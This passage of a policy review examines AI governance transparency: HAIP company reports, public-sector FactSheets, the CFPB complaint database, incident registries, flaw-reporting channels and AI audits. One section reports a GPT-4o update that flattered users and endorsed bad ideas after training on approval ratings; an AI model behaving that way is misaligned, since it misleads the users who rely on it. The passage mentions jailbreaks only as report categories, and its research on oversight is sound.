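*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews held in April and May 2025 with staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the other four were Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google. Most interviewees had written their company's answers, and the researchers promised them anonymity.

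The companies had different readers in mind. Some wanted international bodies to see them as leaders in AI governance, while others hoped to influence regulation. Companies that sell to other businesses wanted material that would help customers choose a supplier. Others wrote for the public, including students looking for jobs.

Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026) describes a University of Tokyo event where several companies later gave their reasons by name. NEC expected the framework to align with future Japanese policy and wanted industry to have a say in it. NTT said that more institutional investors had contacted it since it began talking publicly about its AI governance. That is some evidence for the reputation mechanism, although NTT gave no figures and had also publicised its work in other ways.

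Many interviewees also valued preparing the report because it made departments talk to each other. At the event, Rakuten's representative said the company had found it could adapt many of its existing IT rules to AI. The only person responsible for AI governance at ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, said some questions had shown him things he had overlooked. SoftBank gives the clearest example of a change in practice. In Ema and colleagues' *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2025), it credits participation with better ethics training and more refined rules for using generative AI.

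These accounts are plausible, but the named ones come from an event and a handbook meant to encourage participation. A company with bad experiences would have had little reason to contribute.

The OECD estimates that a report takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can find and coordinate the information. That may be enough time to write the answers, but some companies did much more work than that. Fujitsu's coordinator, for example, had to reconcile the views of researchers, overseas offices and the ethics, quality and security departments. Interviewees told Ema and colleagues that some questions were repetitive or unclear, and that they didn't know whether to describe one model or the whole company. Japanese companies also had to get internal approval around the end of their financial year and write the report in English.

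KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, reduced the work of reporting by giving the questions to generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. The tools drafted answers from public information within seconds, and staff then checked and adjusted them. A reader who already knows KDDI's public documents may learn little from the result. If other companies skip the discussions between departments and publish the draft, they could also lose some of the internal benefits of reporting.

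### Objections to a sample ranking

Every organisation answered the same questions, so someone could score the answers. At a meeting in Tokyo on 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking to company representatives, government officials and academics, some of whom objected strongly. The researchers' paper doesn't set out the criteria or the ranking, so outsiders can't judge whether the objectors disliked this particular method or any ranking at all.

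*Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema and colleagues, July 2025), a set of slides, reports that many companies oppose any ranking or scoring that ignores differences in business model. For example, a phone company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model may know nothing about the model's training data. If a scorer gave it zero for that question, the score would reflect its place in the supply chain. EleutherAI made a similar complaint about the first transparency index. A scorer could address this objection by comparing phone companies with other phone companies.

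Participants also feared that a ranking would discourage companies from reporting. This objection is harder to answer, because a company that reports honestly and comes last may look worse than one that never reports. Some participants wanted companies to get credit for filing a report, whatever was in it. Ema and colleagues largely agree, and they cite Goodhart's law to warn that companies might try to raise their scores instead of becoming more open. Ema and colleagues would leave audits and quality checks to other schemes.

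A company that expects a low score has an interest in opposing scores, and the interviews don't show how far that interest, rather than sincere concern about fairness, explains the companies' objections. Their behaviour in 2025 gives mixed support to their prediction that scoring would discourage participation. Anthropic and Microsoft filed reports under the unscored Hiroshima framework but didn't write reports for that year's scored Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM, Writer and Meta did the reverse, while Amazon, Google, OpenAI and AI21 Labs did both. Scoring may deter some companies, but other factors must also affect whether they take part.

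### Reports that are hard to compare

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) exam
ines the scheme for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. The researchers read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed some of the framework's designers, as well as large developers, companies that deploy AI and civil society groups. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten contributors had moved to Amazon by the time it was published.

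Like the Tokyo researchers, Bogen and colleagues found benefits inside companies. Preparing a report could help an organisation decide who was responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. They also found that outsiders would struggle to compare the results.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, with a median of about 18. A report's length is a poor guide to the quality of an organisation's governance. Microsoft's report was 60 pages long, while Anthropic, which gets the best grades on the AI Safety Index, wrote 10 pages. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, wrote 43 pages, even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

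The organisations also described different things. Thirteen covered company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, and the rest mixed the two or took another approach. A hospital choosing between two suppliers might find that one had described its ethics committee and the other its tests of a single model.

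Even the detailed answers were hard to check. Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Some of this was due to the questions, many of which prompted a company to confirm that it had, say, a privacy policy, but not to explain how the policy worked. Some large developers answered with links to their own documents, which they could later change or delete. Some small firms used their reports partly as advertising.

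Bogen and colleagues suggest that the developers under the most public scrutiny may disclose less detail than they have the staff to provide. This fits the fear of exposure that companies expressed in Tokyo. But those developers also publish long safety documents elsewhere and may not have wanted to repeat them.

### Participation against comparability

The open format let a school in South Korea, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees and Google all file reports. A stricter format would have made their reports easier to compare, but might have forced some of these organisations to answer irrelevant questions or drop out. Ema et al. and Bogen et al. both describe this as a trade-off.

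Flexible reporting also hurts companies with good governance. Disclosure theory predicts that they will reveal their quality to stand out from weaker competitors, but this only works if readers can tell them apart. If a careful company and a careless one both publish 15 pages about their commitment to safety, the careful one gains little. Bogen and colleagues make this point, and add that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose their weaknesses. Making reports more comparable might therefore attract the best companies to a voluntary scheme but drive away the worst, which is a problem if the scheme is meant to include both.

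Businesses accept some kinds of comparison. Business at OECD, which represents companies to the OECD, welcomed a common format that would make risk measures easier to compare, as long as participation stayed voluntary (*Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)*, 2025). Customers could then compare suppliers on the questions that matter to them without a published overall ranking.

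Version 2.0 makes answers more comparable. Microsoft had asked for separate modules for different roles, and the new form at least directs organisations to the questions that suit their role. Answers chosen from a list are also easier to compare than essays. But they are easier to score too, because anyone can count ticks in a public document, whatever the OECD intends. A tick contains less information than even a vague paragraph. If the OECD wants answers that are both comparable and informative, it will probably have to require a short explanation or evidence for the most important ones.

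More organisations filed in 2026 than in the first round, so the early numbers don't show that a stricter format drives organisations away. The rise isn't good evidence that the format attracts them, because ten of the 19 newcomers were French, and the OECD had launched version 2.0 in Paris while France held the G7 presidency. In the first round, nine of the 25 organisations came from Japan, whose government had started the process and promoted it heavily. Encouragement from a company's own government seems to matter at least as much as the design of the form.

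Researchers can also score answers without ranking the organisations that gave them. For example, they could report that most companies gave no test results. The OECD would then know which question to rewrite, and no company would be embarrassed. But a company with no test results would face no pressure to produce any.

### FactSheets for public buyers

A study of American public agencies took this approach and also asked buyers what they could use. The GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments, has a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for companies that want to sell AI systems to its members. Vendors describe what a system is for, how they trained it and how well it performs. The coalition publishes many of the answers in a searchable registry, but its staff mainly check that they are complete.

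For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also scored 39 completed FactSheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure) on each of four subjects. Two researchers scored every answer separately, then settled their disagreements.

Buyers could often learn what a system was for. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for describing intended use and its limits, and many clearly described a task such as processing building permits. But 22 got the lowest score for training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Others reported figures such as 90% accuracy in internal tests, which a city can't interpret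 without knowing what the vendor tested. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so agencies couldn't compare two products on the same test.

Many vendors treated the FactSheet as an advertisement. Some told the researchers that they wanted exposure or to stand out from competitors, and the public registry gave them an audience. One wrote that its system could "revolutionize government operations". Another answered the performance question by saying that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. That could be useful to an office, but it doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

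Some buyers wanted this kind of information. A finance specialist in a small city cared whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked. Other officials wanted to know about training data because they worried about harm to women and people of colour. The same FactSheet had to serve both groups but served the first much better.

Vendors also had reasons for leaving things out. They expected competitors to obtain anything they gave a government, through public records laws if not through the registry. Many had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data that company had used. Answering in confidence might remove the concern about competitors, but vendors still wouldn't know what data was used. Comparing the public FactSheets with the access-restricted ones in the sample would help to test whether vendors disclose more in confidence.

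The FactSheets were most useful for starting conversations with vendors. When a vendor wrote that it managed bias through human review, an official could ask who did the review and what they looked for. One city's privacy specialist said a vendor had given an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it. This supports the Tokyo companies' fear that scoring would reduce candour, although it is one official's account of one vendor. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality from its FactSheet alone, and suggest adding independent audits or trials.

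### Who answered and what they could know

Each study missed people whose answers might have changed its findings.

| Study | Who took part | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ema and colleagues | Staff from 11 companies, all with at least 250 employees | Eight of the first 19 reporting organisations, including every small and medium-sized one, and companies that chose not to report |
| Bogen and colleagues | 110 survey respondents, with researchers the largest group, and some interviewees | People outside the networks, mailing lists and chat groups the team used to find respondents |
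| Kuehnert and colleagues | Nine people from vendors and ten from agencies | Vendors with more than 200 employees, and the residents affected by the agencies' systems |

The gaps in the Tokyo study matter most for the argument about ranking. Companies that stayed away could have said whether fear of comparison kept them out, which participants could only guess. Small companies' views also matter, because these companies might welcome a ranking that put them above a famous competitor, or find the extra work impossible.

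People who write reports can reliably describe their own motives and workload, and buyers can say which answers helped them, but neither group can tell from a report whether a company's AI systems became safer. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had filed reports whether the process helped change their internal policies, but the published findings don't give the number that said yes. That number would be useful, as would a dated list of the changes. SoftBank, for instance, could show which of its rules on generative AI it rewrote while preparing its report, and researchers could then check whether staff followed the new rules and whether incidents became less common.

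## Publishing feedback from users, staff and outside researchers

A company that writes its own governance report decides which failures to mention. Its customers, its staff and the researchers who test its products often know about failures it leaves out, and a public feedback system lets them describe these themselves. The best evidence on whether publishing such feedback improves organisations' behaviour comes from American banking.

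### From a complaint to a consequence

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has collected complaints since 2011 and began publishing them in 2012. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) describes most of the process. For example, a homeowner might complain about a bank that charged a late fee for a mortgage payment that arrived on time.

1. Submission: the homeowner complains online, by phone or by post. Someone else can complain on the homeowner's behalf but has to say so.
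2. Identity check: anyone who opens an online account verifies an email address and a mobile number. The bank then checks that the homeowner is its customer.
3. Reply: the bank has 15 days to answer, or 60 if it needs longer. It labels its answer as money, another remedy or only an explanation.
4. Publication: the bureau removes personal details and publishes the record once the bank has replied, or after 15 days if it hasn't.
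5. Consequence: regulators can use the records to decide which banks to investigate, and customers can use them to choose a bank.

The bureau doesn't verify the allegations in complaints, and companies can keep complaints out of the public database by returning them as suspected fraud. In 2025 they returned about 469,800, and a single credit-reporting company made more than 90% of these returns. That company may have faced far more fraud than any other, but if the accused company can keep a complaint out of public view, someone independent should check a sample of its decisions.

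The published record also doesn't show whether the company fixed the underlying problem. In 2025 companies closed 53% of complaints with an explanation, 37% with a non-monetary remedy, and under 1% with money. These labels are unreliable, because the CFPB found that companies used different definitions of a non-monetary remedy. Even a refunded late fee doesn't show that the bank corrected the system that charged it. A feedback system meant to improve governance should publish each correction and its date, so that the next customer with the same problem can dispute that it was fixed.

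### Publishing reports, counts or replies

An organisation can publish individual reports, totals, its own replies, or some combination. An individual report, such as a homeowner's complaint about a bank, may contain enough detail for another customer to recognise the problem. A total shows whether complaints about late fees, for example, are rising, but not why. The bank's reply shows how it treats people who complain, but only in the bank's own words.

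In 2015 the CFPB began publishing customers' own accounts of what happened, which it calls narratives. Under its *Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Narrative Data* (2015), it published a narrative only if the customer agreed, and only after removing personal information. On 14 August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing narratives and the charts that summarised complaints. It argued that unverified, one-sided accounts misled customers and needlessly harmed companies' reputations.

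Lenders welcomed the decision. AFSA, a trade group, argues in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026) that a complaint is "a claim, not a finding". The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* (2026) describes the change as a way to shield large corporations from scrutiny. The bureau still publishes a basic record of each complaint, including the company, the product and the type of reply. Most records never had a narrative. Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives* found narratives in about 22% of 17.2 million records.

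AFSA is right about any single complaint, but a large number of complaints can be informative even if some are wrong, and researchers have tested this.

### What happened when complaints became public

On 28 March 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published nearly 45,000 mortgage complaints, some of which it had held privately for more than a year. In *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, Dou and Roh (2024) first checked whether these complaints reflected the banks' quality. Banks with more complaints per loan faced more CFPB enforcement over the next five years, paid larger settlements and had lower customer satisfaction scores. The complaints, though unverified, were therefore a somewhat valid measure of how banks treated people.

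Dou and Roh then studied 29 million mortgage applications to 118 banks between 2011 and 2015. To rule out a bank's general decline or a local housing slump, they compared the same banks in different counties. For example, Wells Fargo had many complaints in both McHenry County and Kendall County, Illinois, while Bank of America had many only in McHenry. If publishing complaints matters, Bank of America should do worse relative to Wells Fargo in McHenry than in Kendall.

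Banks lost mortgage applications where they had more complaints. A complaint rate one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference from the average) was associated with a 10.5% fall in applications after the complaints were published. The fall first appeared in 2014 and was larger where customers had more lenders to choose from. Total applications didn't fall, so customers seem to have switched between large banks instead of giving up on a mortgage.

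Unusually high complaint rates also fell faster after publication. About 44% of a difference in complaint rates persisted into the next month before publication, compared with about 37% afterwards. Banks with many complaints accounted for the change. The loss of applications faded in 2016 and 2017, which could mean that the worst banks had improved, but customers may also have stopped paying attention.

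*Are the Voices of Customers Louder When They Are Seen?* (Mazur, 2022) found that banks with more published complaints went on to approve more mortgages than other banks in the same county. The increase was about 0.07% of the average approval rate overall, but 1.5% in low- and moderate-income areas. It was larger in states with stronger consumer protection enforcement and among banks that regulators had already punished for consumer violations. An upcoming routine examination made no significant difference by itself. These effects are small, and higher approval rates don't show that banks treated borrowers better.

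Several other studies looked at different responses:

- Opoku-Agyemang (2017), in *Does Opening Complaints Data Change Company and Consumer Behavior?*, used the period when credit card complaints were public but mortgage complaints weren't. Companies with public complaints were more likely to offer explanations and relief, and to do so on time.
- Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025), in *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure*, studied more than 700 medium-sized banks. Those with published complaints lost deposits, especially deposits too large for government insurance to cover fully, and offered higher interest rates in response.
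- Dou and three other colleagues, in a study described in Public Citizen's *Study finds CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates–of rival banks*, found that rival banks approved more mortgages and opened more branches where the large banks had more complaints. The rivals were learning from their peers, but mainly about where those peers were weak.

Most of this evidence doesn't depend on narratives, because the mortgage studies use the 2013 release, which had none. An exception is a study by Li, a finance researcher at Boston College, which links the 2015 disclosures to smaller racial gaps in mortgage lending. The bureau's 2026 decision therefore keeps the records with the best evidence behind them, although customers will find them harder to use without charts.

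Publication has done less to limit complaints about credit reporting, which made up 88% of the 6.6 million complaints in 2025. Unhappy consumers can switch banks, but they can't leave a credit reporting agency because they don't choose which agencies keep a file on them. Someone rejected by an employer's AI screening tool is in a similar position, because the employer chose the tool.

### Fake reviews and copied complaints

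A company can game public feedback by praising itself or attacking a competitor. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier looked for both in *Promotional Reviews* (2014), which compares hotel reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it, so posting a fake review there meant paying for a room.

Hotels with close competitors had more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than isolated hotels did. The gap was larger when the competitor was an independent hotel with a small owner, and such hotels also had relatively more five-star reviews of their own. Honest guests on the two sites might have different tastes, but that difference shouldn't depend on who owns the hotel next door. The pattern fits the owners' incentives, since a large chain caught faking reviews has more to lose.

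Luca and Zervas found a similar pattern on Yelp in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016). They examined more than 316,000 reviews of Boston restaurants, of which Yelp's software had filtered out about 16% as suspicious. Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, had more positive reviews filtered out, while restaurants facing more competition from similar independent restaurants had more negative reviews filtered out. The filter removes some genuine reviews and misses some fake ones, so 16% is only a rough estimate of the share that were fake.

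Requiring a real transaction makes fakes expensive but doesn't stop a real customer from filing the same complaint many times. Complaints to the CFPB rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025. The bureau attributes part of the increase to credit repair companies, which try to remove bad entries from clients' credit files, and to AI tools that make complaints easy to produce. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026), a fraud analyst's blog post, found that 59.3% of the narratives published in 2025 matched another word for word, up from 3.2% in 2015. Copied text doesn't prove a complaint is false, since honest people use templates too, but it makes the total a poor count of independent problems.

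### Why complaint counts need a denominator

Even a count of entirely honest complaints can put companies in the wrong order. Suppose two companies run chatbots.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 5 million |
| Published complaints | 1,000 | 300 |
| Complaints per million users | 20 | 60 |
| Share of problems that users report | 5% | 30% |
| Estimated problems per million users | 400 | 200 |

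Complaint counts depend on how easy it is to complain, so they can mislead even when adjusted for the number of users. Company A may receive more complaints than Company B in total but only a third as many per user. A could still be the worse company if it hides its complaint form while B puts a report button beside every answer. Small changes to a form can matter a lot. When the US Federal Trade Commission redesigned its complaint website, completed complaints rose by 28% in a month, although the number of visitors did not increase.

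Dou and Roh could divide complaints by loans because American lenders have to report their mortgages. AI companies have no equivalent duty to publish how many people use each product and for what. The share of problems that users report is even harder to find, but a scorer could estimate it by asking a random sample of users whether anything went wrong and whether they reported it.

### Public databases of AI incidents

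The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor publish descriptions of harm involving AI, mostly from news reports. A company doesn't have to reply to an entry about its product. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases contain only information that someone has published or volunteered, while developers may hold much fuller records of the same events.

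*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The people running the database then have to find the report and decide that it falls within the database's scope. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, fewer than 2% would appear in the database. Sudden, dramatic harms to vocal English speakers are the most likely to be included.

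The gaps affect some people more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, but journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms described every case, so it includes no child's own account. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, also rarely produce an event that anyone reports.

Counting these incidents by company could penalise companies for being open. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible in its data. The registry's largest block of records came from a single independent research site. Trends over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine.

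Researchers can still use the databases to check what companies disclose. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to US financial regulators. The test is lenient because an incident counts as covered if the company disclosed that type of risk, even if it never described the incident. The comparison also leaves out companies that didn't file, such as OpenAI, which was private. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Google's parent, Alphabet.

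An entry shows that something went wrong, but usually not whether anyone fixed it. As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues, collecting reports doesn't reduce risk unless someone works out the causes and changes practice.

### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Researchers often find a flaw before it harms anyone, but they need somewhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

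The policies also excluded many of the problems that the public hears about. Companies usually accepted reports of ways to copy a model (90%) or hijack it with hidden instructions (71%). They much less often accepted reports of harmful output (45%), jailbreaks that get past a model's safeguards (27%) or made-up facts (17%). Yet most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with the policies concerned harmful content. A company could therefore publish an excellent record on the flaws it accepts while rejecting the complaints that matter most to users.

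Reporting to several companies is harder still. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Nine allowed some form of public disclosure, but the paper found little evidence that AI developers published reports themselves or shared them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

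Longpre and colleagues built a pilot tool to reduce this work. A researcher answers three yes-or-no questions, which determine the rest of the form, and must complete only six fields. The tool can then send the report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and several organisations promised to connect their systems to it. But the tool can't make a developer reply or publish a correction, and its makers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

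### Public consultation and staff concerns

In the clearest recent example of feedback changing a model, the feedback came mostly through social media. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. Their complaints helped expose the problem, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) identified a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely cause. In effect, training the model to earn approval had made it worse, much as Goodhart's law would predict.

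Companies have also asked the public about the rules for their models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It changed some of the rules and explained why it hadn't adopted other suggestions. This gave outsiders a list of what changed, which the complaint database doesn't provide. But OpenAI chose the questions and had no duty to act on the answers, and outsiders can't tell which changes it would have made without the survey.

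Anthropic had tried a more open format in 2023, when about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The company trained an experimental model on the result. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models, a documented but small change for a consultation of that size.

Staff know more than survey respondents but risk more by speaking. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to consider their objections to a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the former employees may have had little influence of their own. Public criticism seems to have more effect when a regulator can act on it,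 as with the banks in Mazur's study.

### Objections to publishing feedback

People may stay silent if they fear retaliation. An employee could lose a job, and a researcher could face a lawsuit for testing a model without permission. An intermediary can reduce this risk by verifying people's identities without revealing them to the company or the public, and companies can promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Withholding names works less well for individual complaints, since a bank can't refund a late fee without knowing which customer was charged. Staff may also be identifiable without their names if they describe a meeting that only three people attended.

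Coordinated campaigns call for the opposite remedy, finding out more about who is complaining. The CFPB now requires people who open online accounts to verify a phone number and plans to check addresses. But National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* reports fears that such checks will deter older people and low-income families with real complaints. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Kim (2026) accused the bureau of eroding its complaint programme. A gentler approach is to group identical complaints and publish the number of submissions and the number of distinct texts. Readers could then see a campaign without the bureau having to decide whether it was honest.

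Privacy is a reason to publish less detail, but not necessarily to publish nothing. The CFPB asked for consent before publishing narratives, and it shortened or removed postcodes for areas with fewer than 20,000 people. Reports about AI can also include private conversations or instructions for repeating an attack. A developer can publish the date of a report immediately, so that outsiders can see how long the repair takes, and withhold the technical details until it has fixed the flaw. Sending sexual images of children can be a crime even when they are evidence, so FLARE-AI directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report.

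Public feedback also favours people with the time and confidence to complain, and publishing it can benefit some groups more than others. Dou and Roh found that white applicants moved away from banks with severe complaints more than minority applicants did. A better complaint form won't reach people who don't know that an AI system made a decision about them. An organisation can reach some of them by surveying a random sample of the people its system affects, and it can publish the results beside the complaints. If the survey finds a problem that hardly anyone has complained about, the organisation knows its feedback system is missing people.

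## Audits, penalties and limited disclosure

A customer survey can reveal that a chatbot shows people each other's account details, but it can't show whether the company tested for that fault or ignored the result. An auditor with access to internal records can find out, and the threat of a penalty gives the company a reason not to lie about it. Software companies and defence contractors have faced audits and penalties over scores much like those that AI companies now receive.

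### Maturity levels in the software industry

Software companies have advertised their maturity levels since the 1990s, the closest precedent for publishing a level for AI governance. The current model, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), descends from Carnegie Mellon's original and has five levels: initial, managed, defined, quantitatively managed and optimizing. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, note that such models are common in software development, particularly on US government projects, so a high level can help a company win work.

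A company that wants a CMMI maturity level hires an authorised appraiser, who leads a team that can include the company's own employees. The team reads documents and interviews staff on a sample of projects to check that they follow the practices the model requires. One serious gap in the level 3 practices keeps the whole unit at level 2. The rating lasts three years. The organisation that runs CMMI puts a result in its searchable public list only if the company agrees, so a company can keep a disappointing result out of it.

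A level covers only the unit that the appraisers examined, which may be one division of a much larger company. Advertisements can easily leave that out. In 2004 the magazine *CIO* reported that some outsourcing companies were exaggerating their levels, or lying about them, to win American customers. The report shows that inflated claims occurred, but not how common they were.

A public list makes outright lies easy to catch, because a customer can look up the unit, the level and the date. It does less about appraisals that cover only a small part of a company, and nothing about appraisers who are lenient with the company paying them. An AI company that advertises a governance level should therefore name the unit and the appraiser as well as the scale.

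### False scores in US defence contracting

Contractors that handle sensitive US military information usually have to score their own cybersecurity. They start with 110 points, one for each requirement in a federal security standard. They then subtract 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement they haven't met, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The possible deductions total 313, so the lowest score is -203.

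The contractor files its score in a government database called the Supplier Performance Risk System. Defence officials can see the score, but the public and competitors can't. The Defense Department treats a self-assessed score as low-confidence information until its own assessors check it.

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a software company in Massachusetts, filed a score of 104. A company could get that score by missing two requirements, one worth 5 points and one worth 1. In July 2022 a consultant told MORSECORP that its score was actually -142, which means it should have deducted 252 points instead of 6. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

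MORSECORP admitted these facts in its 2025 settlement, along with other failures, such as using an outside email host without ensuring that it met the required security standards. The $4.6 million therefore wasn't a penalty for the score alone. Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, identifies this as the first settlement of its kind based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outsider gave it a lower one.

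Officials had the false score for more than two years and couldn't tell from the number that anything was wrong. The case began when someone inside the company sued on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens do this and gives them a share of any money recovered. Foley (2025), another law firm, identifies him as MORSECORP's head of security. He received $851,000.

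Contractors can also file a score for the wrong thing. In 2024 US prosecutors alleged that Georgia Tech had filed a 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist, so the score applied to none of the systems that held military information. The university's research corporation paid $875,000 in 2025 to settle the case, without any finding of liability. The software company that advertises one division's level as its own does something similar but less serious, since its level describes a real division.

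Penalising companies for failing to correct a score could discourage them from hiring a consultant who might find it wrong. The False Claims Act reduces this problem by also covering deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, though prosecutors may find these harder to prove than actual knowledge documented in a consultant's letter. Requiring an outside assessment is a more direct solution. The Defense Department began adding a certification programme to its contracts in November 2025, and many contractors will eventually need an outside assessor to confirm their scores.

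An AI company that gives a flattering answer to a university's survey doesn't face this kind of liability, because no government payment depends on the answer. Consumer protection and securities laws can still apply to misleading public statements.

### What an audit could add for AI companies

Homewood and colleagues propose that outsiders check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. They call this a compliance review and distinguish it from a review of whether the framework is adequate, so a company with weak promises could pass easily. SaferAI judges how demanding the promises are but can't see whether the company keeps them.

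Suppose a company has promised that an engineer will always be on call for incidents. A reviewer could check an organisation chart to see whether anyone has the job, and internal documents to see whether a procedure exists. Interviews would show whether the engineers know the procedure, and a surprise drill would show whether it works. Each step provides better evidence but takes more staff time and exposes more confidential information.

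The reviewer also has to decide what counts as keeping a promise. They can grade the promise as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to judgement, or break it into specific controls, such as a named person and a quarterly check, and test whether each exists. They could also use a maturity scale. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, a company promises to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 1, it does little or no forecasting. At level 3, it follows a documented process and uses the forecasts in its decisions, which would normally count as compliance. At level 5, its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, and the reviewer can recalculate the accuracy scores.

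Level 5 in this example is unusually hard to game, because it depends on whether the forecasts came true. Most governance practices don't produce such a clear outcome. Homewood and colleagues also think that a full maturity scale is more than a compliance review needs, since only one level serves as the pass mark.

There is some general evidence that reviews improve behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. But staff may hide problems if they fear retaliation or if their pay depends on a launch, and a reviewer that wants to keep a large client may be too lenient. Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

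After the review, the company could disclose one of four things:

- **Nothing.** Staff may speak more freely to the reviewer, but outsiders get no assurance at all.
- **A statement that a review took place.** Nuclear power plants can announce that their international association has reviewed them while keeping the findings confidential. Unless the statement includes the result, a company that did badly can issue the same statement as one that did well.
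- **A summary report.** This gives the company more reason to fix problems, but it may leave out the worst findings. Having the reviewer write the summary reduces that risk.
- **A detailed report with planned corrections.** Outsiders can check later whether the company made the corrections, and other companies can learn from them. The company may also redact a lot, and readers will wonder whether it is hiding secrets or embarrassments.

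A company can combine these options, for example by publishing the overall result and giving a summary to governments and large customers. Homewood and colleagues think leading AI companies could do at least this in their first review.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices, including its use of unreleased models, against outside standards. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. AAL-2 involves more access to confidential information and covers the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

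These levels rate the audit, not the company, so an AAL-2 audit could find that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company could easily obscure this in a press release, as software companies did with the scope of their levels. An auditor should therefore always publish the conclusion alongside the assurance level.

Both proposals have contributors from METR and SaferAI, nonprofits that might carry out such work. Brundage and colleagues want an independent body to supervise the auditors, and rules to stop companies from seeking out favourable ones.

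### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators see and publish

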